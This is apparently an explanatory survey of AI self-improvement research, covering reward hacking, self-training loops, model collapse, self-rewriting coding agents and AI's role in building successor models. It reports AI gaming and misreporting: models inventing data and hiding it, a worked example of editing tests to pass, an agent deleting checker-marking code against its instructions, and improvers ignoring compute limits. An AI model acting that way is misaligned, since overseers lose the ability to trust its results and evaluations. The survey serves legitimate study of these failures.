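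The reviewers had an unfair advantage because they had read the complete papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of those that the researchers called unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so we don't know how often experts would disagree with each other. The models could detect gross errors. When the team gave 100 sound proposals experiments that clearly didn't fit their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

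The newest models in this test date from early 2026, and later ones may do better. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise sound methods, and a well-designed experiment can still answer a question that wasn't worth funding.

Good judgement also includes knowing when to give up. Yang and colleagues built 33 research tasks that nobody could honestly complete as described, for example because a data file was empty. They gave the tasks to seven AI models and found problems in 34.2% of the 231 runs. Explicit misconduct occurred in 15.6% of runs. The other problem cases involved careless or flawed work but not dishonesty, so the 34.2% figure is not a rate of dishonesty, though it is often quoted as one.

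The results varied a lot between tasks. No model tuned its work on the test data or reported only its favourable scores, both well-known bad practices in machine learning. In tasks with missing data, however, 80.9% of runs had problems. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a table with nine column headings and no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, and it used invented readings to draw up a maintenance schedule for machines that weren't in the data.

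The original instructions forbade the models to stop or report failure, so Yang and colleagues repeated the missing-data tasks without that restriction. The models made up data about as often as before (56% of runs, compared with 57%), but the share that hid it fell from 21% to 3%.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three tasks for each type of problem and the researchers marked the runs themselves. They also tried to automate the marking by giving a language model the checklist for each task, but it was less than 85% accurate, even when it could see everything the agent had done. A self-improving system that relied on such a judge would sometimes reward invented results.

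### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the evaluator without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure. It can happen even with simple program tests.

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. A programmer supplies four tests, with the correct answers: 1900 (no), 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). The agent's first program checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, so it gets 1900 wrong. The agent can now pass the last test in several ways:

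1. It can add the rule about century years.
2. It can add a line that answers "no" for 1900 and leave everything else alone.
3. It can edit the test so that the expected answer for 1900 is "yes".

Each change raises the score to four out of four. The special line for 1900 leaves the program wrong about 2100, and the edited test leaves it wrong about both years. If training rewards the number of tests passed, it strengthens whichever change the agent made, even if the agent had no wish to cheat.

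The programmer can store the tests where the agent can't edit them, as Lenat did with part of Eurisko. Hidden tests that use other years would catch the special line. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on coding agents, also argues for keeping the evaluator outside the system. But it says that recursive self-improvement would require a system to make its own tests harder without learning to game them, and that no public system does this yet.

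Beyond individual tricks, training might also teach a model the more general habit of aiming for whatever its grader rewards. Such a model may look perfectly helpful as long as the grader rewards what users want. Its behavior differs from a helpful model's only when the grader rewards something else, which is also when the grader's score is misleading.

A system can sometimes detect that its measure has failed. Chen and colleagues describe an AI system that ran several rounds of training on another model without human help. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an outside test stayed the same. The system began to treat a record internal score as a warning sign, which it could do only because it had the outside test for comparison.

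### Will the gap close?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect this is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt, and programs can produce such scores by the million for code and mathematics. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to automate. In 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would extend this training to every field, but nothing had appeared by April 2026.

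METR has since added more open-ended tasks to its tests, as described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and found none clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their coding kept improving quickly.

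One reason to expect the gap to close is that people can often create better feedback. Researchers can test a claim about a material by measuring it in a laboratory, and a more accurate simulator can replace some of those experiments. Judges are improving too. Chen and colleagues describe methods that break one overall verdict into many yes-or-no questions, and report that AI-written marking schemes are catching up with expert-written ones. In a separate study of Anthropic, METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks to further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

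Both sides have evidence, and they may both be right about different tasks. AI can improve both where feedback is easy to get and where it is hard to get, even as the gap between the two widens. The optimistic case is strongest where a true answer exists and the difficulty is getting it sooner or more cheaply. It is weaker for the bus timetable, because better measurements won't settle how much a villager's journey should count.

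Research involves both judging proposed directions and coming up with them, which Chen and colleagues treat as separate tasks. A better judge would help evaluate proposals, but it wouldn't come up with questions nobody has thought of. They cite an early theory that a task is interesting to the extent that it is likely to help with later discoveries, but researchers have not yet turned this theory into a benchmark.

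## What happens when a model is its own teacher?

Researchers often let language models invent their own practice questions, and some let them mark the answers too. People take a long time to write good exercises, whereas a model can write 10,000 for a single round of training. The basic loop has three steps:

1. The model answers each question several times.
2. A checker, or the model itself, decides which answers to keep.
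3. The training code adjusts the weights so that the model gives answers like those more often.

The new model then starts again at step 1. How much the model can improve this way depends mostly on how its answers are marked in step 2. If a separate program marks them, the loop resembles AlphaZero's, in which the rules of the game determine who won. If the model marks its own answers, it can only learn from mistakes it can detect.

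### Can a model find its own mistakes?

An early test gave a discouraging answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again. This involved no training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the correct answers available |
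|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Reviewing their own work made both models perform worse. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer in mathematics, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

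Earlier studies had reported improvements, but they used the correct answers to stop the model as soon as it was right, as in the last column. Under that rule the model never abandons a right answer, so further attempts can't lower its score. On a multiple-choice test, such as the one for common sense, even random guesses would raise the score.

The team also had several copies of ChatGPT debate each other's answers. This worked better than asking once, but not as well as voting, which means taking the most common answer. With nine answers per question, debate reached 83.0% and voting reached 88.2%.

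These models are now several generations old, and the GPT-4 scores come from only 200 questions per test. Later work has mostly qualified the finding. Chen and colleagues report that models revise more usefully when a task has explicit requirements they can check, such as a word limit. In literary translation, revision improves style more than accuracy of meaning. Most new systems let the model check its work against something external, such as the result of running its code.

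### The gap between answering and marking

A model can still improve by marking its own answers if it is better at marking answers than at producing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this advantage the generation-verification gap. It is the accuracy of the answers the model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then approves 70 of its answers, of which 56 are right. The gap between the accuracy of the approved answers (80%) and that of all its answers (60%) is 20 percentage points. A successor that learns to answer like the approved set will get about 80% right.

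But the successor was trained on the 14 wrong answers that its predecessor approved, so its remaining mistakes are largely ones it would approve too. If it approves right and wrong answers equally often, the approved answers are no more accurate than the rest, so the gap is zero and another round of training won't improve the model.

Song and colleagues ran the loop on school mathematics with models of 7 billion to 72 billion weights. The gap shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds, and larger models took no longer than smaller ones.

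The size of the gap depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point for every model in the main comparison, because recognising the right answer requires the same fact as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles only the largest models gained, even though a grid is much easier to check than to solve. One with 72 billion weights solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the solutions it approved were correct. Most smaller models apparently couldn't check a finished grid reliably.

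### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality implies that a model without outside feedback can't gain information about the world, so these improvements need another explanation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that they come from "sharpening", in which training brings out knowledge the model already has but rarely expresses.

Suppose we ask a model for 17 × 24. It gives the right answer, 408, in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time. One attempt will probably be wrong, but if we ask 50 times and take the most common answer, we'll almost certainly get 408. That takes 50 times as much computation. After training on its most common answers, the model may get 408 on the first attempt nearly every time.

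Huang, Block and colleagues tested a similar method on seven models and six kinds of task. They generated 50 answers to each question and chose the one to which the model itself gave the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of picking the most likely next piece of text at each step. For some tasks, they then trained models on the chosen answers. The trained models kept much of the benefit without having to generate repeated answers.

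The same training would make the model consistently wrong if its most common answer had been 398. It also can't help if the model never produces the right answer. In a related result from Song and colleagues, the model was right more often on its first attempt after several rounds, but it solved fewer problems than before when given many attempts. Some correct but rare answers had disappeared.

Sharpening can still make a large practical difference. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 40% of the time, it completes the task about once in 10,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. To a user this looks like a new ability, even though the model could already do every step.

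### Absolute Zero: a code runner marks the work

Programming offers a better marker than the model's own opinion. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write short programs and then ask itself questions about them. Suppose it writes a program that doubles a number and subtracts 3, and chooses the input 5. A code runner executes the program and finds that the output is 7. The model can now practise on three kinds of question:

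- What does this program return for 5?
- Which input makes this program return 7?
- Which program turns these inputs into these outputs?

The code runner marks the answers, so the model doesn't have to judge them. The model also earns a reward for setting questions that are hard but possible for it to answer. A question that it always or never answers correctly earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so a question it gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75.

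The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the trained models on standard problems in programming and mathematics:

| Weights in the model | Programming score, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
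| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the models had practised only on programs. The middle model's average rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model of its size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more. All of the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, so the "zero" in the name applies only to this last stage of training.

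Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, asked whether this training does more than sharpening. They found that the trained models did better with a few attempts per problem and the original models did better with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. They also argue that such training can't reach a solution to which the original model gives zero probability.

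That limit is weaker than it sounds, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. A solution may still be too rare to turn up in practice, but training can change that. If the solution needs an unusual first step and training makes that step common, the whole solution becomes much easier to find.

### How the questions go wrong

R-Zero, another system from 2025, uses a similar loop for ordinary mathematics questions, which a code runner cannot check. One copy of a model writes questions, and another answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when about half the answers match the most common one, which is meant to keep the questions moderately difficult.

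A badly worded question also produces disagreement. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero discards questions with too much or too little agreement, but this filter lowered that share further, to about 28% in the fifth round.

The questions had also become repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares only the wording, so it had split the most common type into 22 supposedly different groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that such systems also check for repetition only within the current batch, so a questioner can return to the same questions in later rounds without a penalty.

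R-Zero's average mathematics score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 in three rounds and then fell. After ten rounds it was 11.6 points below where it had started. To test whether faulty questions were partly to blame, Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another copy on the same set with the invalid questions repaired. The first copy scored 46.5 and the second scored 49.9.

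They then built a version that rejects invalid questions and compares questions by meaning instead of wording. After ten rounds it was 5.75 points above its starting score and still improving. But it had a teacher at the start, because it learned to recognise invalid questions from examples labelled by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, suggest that chess avoids this problem because a player has to play well to keep troubling an opponent. A questioner can instead find a few templates that reliably confuse the answering model, without learning what makes a question hard. To keep the questioner from settling on fixed phrases, they forbid a random quarter of its vocabulary in each batch. This raised the average score after training from 39.4 to 43.8 with an 8-billion-weight model. With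 a model half that size, the score fell from 38.3 to 36.5, though forbidding only 15% of the vocabulary helped slightly.

### A checker can't tell which questions are worth asking

A model that writes its own practice problems can end up writing poor ones even when every answer is checked. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the proof language Lean to check answers in much longer training runs than those in earlier studies. One copy of a model tried to prove 3,323 target theorems, and another wrote easier theorems for practice. After millions of attempts, the second copy was writing long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. Lean confirmed the proofs, but the extra practice did little to help the first copy prove the targets.

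The team therefore added a third copy, called the Guide, which scored each practice theorem for its relevance and simplicity. With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed similar to the targets. After 200 rounds, the model had solved more targets than a related model almost 100 times its size. This comparison favours the smaller model because it had made over six million attempts at the targets and practice theorems, while the larger one had four per target.

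A better comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model. That method failed to solve 1,346 of the targets in four million attempts. The system with the Guide solved almost 10% of these in eight million attempts. This is good evidence that practice problems a model writes for itself can help it solve problems it would otherwise be very unlikely to solve.

However, the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading many practice theorems and noting their flaws. People therefore set much of the standard for a useful theorem, while Lean checked whether the proofs were correct. Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide would also have to learn before the method could solve the hardest problems.

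Some loops keep improving for longer than others. *MM-Zero* (2026), a system for questions about images, was still improving in its fifth and last round, whereas *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, made most of its gains within about 50 training steps. *RemoteZero* (2026) levelled off after six rounds on a fixed set of geographical questions but kept improving when its developers added new ones. Questions from outside the loop can evidently help even if nobody supplies the answers.

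Chen and Li (2026) give the optimists some theoretical support. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, they prove that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. They assume that theorems are well connected, so that a prover that has proved some can find others nearby, and that training is guaranteed to give the prover certain abilities.

Schaul suggests how a self-improvement loop might work beyond mathematics. A model could play many narrow "language games", such as negotiations or debates, each with its own score. No single score would have to capture everything we care about, but something would still have to choose which games are worth playing. Schaul thinks choosing games is easier than judging every answer, partly because we can decide whether to keep a game after seeing what the model has learned from it.

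### Copies of copies

All these loops select what the successor learns from. If a successor trains on whatever its predecessor writes, nothing pushes it to improve. It would become an exact copy if training were perfect and the text unlimited, but with limited text, successors gradually get worse, which is known as model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024.

Suppose a word makes up 1% of a model's output, and we train the next model on a sample of 100 words. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain this word. If so, the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain facts and phrases much rarer than one word in 100.

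In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Hector Zenil and colleagues calculate the average loss of diversity for a simple version of this process. They measure diversity as the chance that two random words from the model differ. If each successor copies the frequencies in a sample of N words, diversity falls by an average of one part in N per generation. After 200 generations, about 13% of the diversity is left with samples of 100 words, while the loss is negligible with samples of a million.

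Critics replied that developers don't have to throw away the original data. In the studies that Zenil and colleagues summarise, collapse can occur when each generation's text replaces the previous training data, but adding the new text to the original data can prevent it. A rare word that one model misses is then still in the data for the next one to learn. Correcting or filtering the generated text can also help.

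### How much outside data is enough?

The current version of Zenil's paper corrects a stronger claim, that the share of outside data must always stay above some fixed minimum. The correction follows from a short calculation. Let α be the share of outside data in one round of training:

next model = α × outside data + (1 − α) × current model

Suppose a word makes up 10% of the outside data, but the model uses it 30% of the time, an error of 20 percentage points. If α is 10%, the next model uses the word 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28% of the time. The error is now 18 points, or 90% of what it was. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − α, so after *n* rounds:

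share of the initial error that remains = (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − α*n*)

The result depends on how α changes from round to round:

| Share of outside data in each round | Error left after 1 round | After 3 | After 20 | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 90% | 73% | 12% | 0.003% | None |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 50% | 25% | 4.8% | 1.0% | None |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 75% | 62.5% | 52% | 50.5% | Half |

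In the middle row, the product after 20 rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 20/21, which cancels to 1/21. The share of outside data and the error both shrink towards zero. In the bottom row, the share also shrinks towards zero, but half of the error remains forever.

As long as no round uses only outside data, the error disappears if the shares add up to a total that grows without limit, and remains otherwise. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number we choose, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on never reaches 0.65.

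This calculation leaves out the random losses that cause model collapse. Outside data can overcome these losses too if its shares add up to an unlimited total over the rounds and the *number* of outside examples per round keeps growing. For instance, a round with 100 examples might include 10 from outside, and a later round with 10,000 might include 100. The share falls from 10% to 1%, but the amount of outside data grows tenfold.

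Even when the error vanishes, the model has only learned to match the outside data. If those data are human writing, it learns to imitate people. To do better than its data, it needs an evaluator that ranks some outputs above others. Zenil and colleagues accept that game rules, proof checkers and measurements of a program's speed can all serve as evaluators, even when people write almost none of the training data. They object to a loop in which the same model supplies the proposals, the training target and the judgement. In such a loop, a rising score may mean only that the model's outputs match its own judgements more closely.

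They consider a broad chain of successors harder than chess, because its evaluator would also have to improve, and there would have to be a way to tell when a new evaluator was worse. The claim in the paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are "not near" without what they call symbolic model synthesis rules out much less than it suggests. They define this synthesis as building and testing explicit structures such as programs or equations, and they count neural networks that do so. They also say that leading developers already use some of it, in models such as Fable and Astra.

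## What have programs that rewrite their own code achieved?

Self-training changes a model's weights. A program can also improve while its model stays the same, by rewriting the code around the model, called the scaffold, much as Eurisko rewrote its heuristics. Several systems have done this since 2023, and most produced agents that score higher on programming tests. It is harder to tell whether the later agents are also better at making successors.

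### An improver that improves itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called the seed improver. It takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Because the seed improver is itself a program, it can work on its own code. STOP scores an improver by the average score of the programs it produces on sample tasks. The highest-scoring improver from each round then rewrites itself in the next, while the language model stays the same.

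In the main task, a program had to work out which digits of a ten-digit binary number determine its label, although some of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the average score started at about 61% and rose over the first three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it started at 65% and fell. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed changes such as replacing random bits of text, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver, which was longer. Some runs ended with an improver that returned its input unchanged, so nothing could improve after that. With Mixtral, the score also fell, but more slowly. The difference between GPT-4 and the other two models resembles von Neumann's idea of a critical size, below which machines build only simpler machines, though three models are too few to show where such a threshold lies.

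The team then took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had written and compared it with the seed improver on five new tasks. Both started from the same solutions:

| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The digit task with no wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
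| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The new improver was better at improving these programs, but Zelikman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make it better at improving improvers. The scoring could also be exploited. When the team didn't enforce limits on computing, improvers that ignored them scored higher and won. A flaw in one scoring rule allowed a reported accuracy of over 1,000%.

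### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. An agent may change its tools, prompts and way of working. It can't change the model, the benchmark or the rules of the search, which repeats four steps:

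1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts some benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score, and less likely if it already has many working children. An agent that scores 30% and has no children gets slightly more weight (0.12) than one that scores 50% and has four (0.10). The search therefore keeps returning to agents that looked unpromising at first. The score dropped twice along the best agent's line of descent.

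After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in published software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to try a task several times and choose the best attempt.

The team also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks:

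| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for recursion because it tests a version in which the agents still change but the first agent makes all the edits. The full system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench than this version, which suggests that its later agents were better editors. They also broke their successors less often, with 51.3% of new agents still able to edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the edits. But a full run cost about $22,000 and each reduced run about $10,000, so extra computing may explain part of the difference.

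Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent beat the first by only about one point with either of two Claude models.

Claude sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run, and in a side experiment the researchers wanted the system to stop this. The scaffold marked every genuine use of a tool, and a checker looked for imitations of these marks in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that made the marks, against its instructions. The checker then found nothing, but the problem remained. Agents gamed the score like this more often when they could see the checker's code.

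### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin system is built on the assumption that an agent with a high score will have good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own score only weakly predicted the best score among its descendants. The correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks was 0.29, where 0 would mean no prediction and 1 perfect prediction. One likely reason is that a change can help an agent solve the test tasks without helping it edit code, or can even make its code harder to edit later.

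Their system instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agents A and B have each attempted ten tasks, and so have their two children:

| | Own score | Children's scores | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 out of 10 | 4 and 5 | 15 out of 30 |
| B | 5 out of 10 | 7 and 8 | 20 out of 30 |

A has the better score, but the Huxley system is more likely to choose B as the next parent. In its own runs, pooled scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the best later result when agents with more test results were given more weight. When every agent counted equally, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.51.

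With the same starting agent and 800 task attempts each, the Huxley system's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks and the Darwin system's solved 53.3%. That is a difference of only two tasks. The saving in processor time is more impressive, since the Huxley system used 517 hours and the Darwin system used 1,231. In a longer Huxley run on all 500 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The starting agent in that run already scored higher than the Darwin system's best agent had with its older model. The tasks weren't identical, but using a newer model may have helped about as much as 80 rounds of rewriting.

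The final agent also outscored the starting agent on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, 40.1% to 34.8%. A leading agent designed by people scored 39.6% with the same model.

The performance of an agent's descendants is an imperfect measure of how well the agent improves other agents. Descendants inherit the agent's code as well as its way of making changes, so they can do well just because that code was already good.

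### How to test for a better improver

We can separate the two with the controlled comparison that Han and colleagues recommend. Suppose W has spent a week cutting a sorting program from 1,000 steps on a typical list to 600, and has also rewritten its own improver. We give the old and new improvers the original 1,000-step program and an hour of computing each, and neither may change itself during the test. We measure their results on lists that neither has seen, and repeat the test five times:

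| Run | Steps after the old improver | Steps after the new improver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 700 |
| 2 | 780 | 740 |
| 3 | 760 | 640 |
| 4 | 840 | 720 |
| 5 | 800 | 700 |
| Average | 800 | 700 |

The old improver saves 200 steps on average and the new one saves 300. The new improver's worst run beats the old one's best, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Each improver had an hour. If we had instead allowed each one 50 proposals, the new one might have won just by using more computing on each proposal.

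This test shows that the new W is better at improving sorting programs. For a chain of successors, we also need to know whether it is better at writing improvers. We could have each version write its own replacement, again with the same amount of computing, and compare the two replacements with the same test.

### Rewriting the improver

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the first of these. They wanted to fix a weakness in the Darwin system, which is that it relies on self-editing being a programming task. An agent that practices programming gets better at editing its own code, but one that practices poetry might not. People had also written the step that turns failures into suggestions for coding, and the system couldn't change that step. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes changes in one program, and it can rewrite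 both.

The hyperagents first practised on two kinds of task: predicting which research papers a conference had accepted, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The team then froze the evolved improvers and let each make up to 50 agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They also tried carrying over only one part of the hyperagent:

| What carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading accuracy |
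|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that does the task | 10 points |
| Only the improver | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

People had adapted one version of the Darwin system to the earlier tasks, but its improvers produced no gains on the new task. The evolved hyperagents had written code to track scores across generations and kept notes on what had worked. One noted that a recent change had overcorrected, so the paper reviewer now accepted 94% of papers.

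This is the clearest evidence from any of these systems that a program became better at improving other programs. But the size of the gain is misleading, because the starting agents scored zero for giving their answers in the wrong format, and an improver could gain a lot just by fixing that. In a longer test of 200 rounds, in which the improvers could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience seems to have sped up progress without clearly raising the final score. In coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin system.

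The model, tasks and evaluation method stayed fixed throughout, and the team doesn't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. Zhang and colleagues concluded in their paper on introspection that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

### Changing the evaluator too

In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, a system improves against an evaluator it can't change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve too. Agents that write code, papers or proofs develop alongside agents that judge them. Each judge stays in place for a set period, after which a new judge replaces it only if the new one does better on separate examples with known answers, such as grades from human experts. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, because the two judges'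 scores aren't comparable.

The team tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The best agent passed 82.1% of the tasks that the search had not used. A Huxley-style search without the evolving judge reached 75.0%, and the model in a simple scaffold reached 68.8%. The model in the simple scaffold scored 83.0% at its high reasoning setting, so evolving the scaffold raised the score about as much as letting the model think for longer.

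The results are less certain where no program can check the work. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the evolved writer, compared with 21.8% of those by a writer from a search with a fixed judge. But the strictest reviewer accepted only 5%, and no human reviewed the papers. In mathematics, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, slightly higher than the 4.07 for a prover designed by people, but this lead disappeared without the evolved grader on the panel.

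Evolving the judges can also correct a bias. The fixed search had produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and it ended up with a reviewer that accepted both at similar rates.

The examples with known answers provide an external signal that keeps the judges from drifting towards whatever the agents produce. The experiments compare finished agents, so they show that the whole search worked better, but they don't show that its later agents were better at making improvements.

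### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrites other programs, not itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, uses language models to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. Only high-scoring programs that work correctly join the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used the system to speed up encryption on Google's chips. The search also keeps some programs because they differ from the rest, for much the same reason that the Darwin system keeps its archive.

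AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical constructions. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses too, including scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. Some of AlphaEvolve's algorithms have sped up the training of Google's own models.

This creates a kind of loop, because a model helps to train later models that could power AlphaEvolve. But the loop is weak unless the savings are large. If a faster routine cut training time by 1%, Google could train the next model for slightly longer at the same cost, but this would hardly make that model better at finding faster routines. Within a single run of AlphaEvolve, as with W in its first week, the programs get better while the search method and the models that propose changes stay the same.

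People can improve the search method, and some have built rival versions of it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared its own system with two of these under matched settings and budgets, and its system did better than both on six of nine problems. The comparison was fair, but people wrote all three systems.

Getting the scoring program right can take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months on the scoring program. They often realized that they had forgotten to state a requirement only after they saw AlphaEvolve's first results.

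## How much of the work of building its successor can AI do today?

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs and leaves people to define "better". Building a new AI model involves many more steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has listed over sixty tasks in six phases. Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations:

1. Decide: the team chooses this problem over others and sets aside some computing power for it.
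2. Design: someone suggests adding worked solutions to the training data, and plans to train two small models, one with the solutions and one without.
3. Build: the team writes the code and prepares the data.
4. Run: the team trains both models and watches for crashes.
5. Analyse: the team compares the models and checks that the difference isn't luck.
6. Communicate: the team reports the result, and the laboratory then has to decide whether to use the change in its next large model.

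AI now does much of the work in the middle phases. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were using agents more in every phase, but that high-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output.

### Code, experiments and training runs

Writing code was the first part of the work to change. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. A typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude also fixes faults in running systems. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take a person two or three days.

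Claude is very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would speed up much less.

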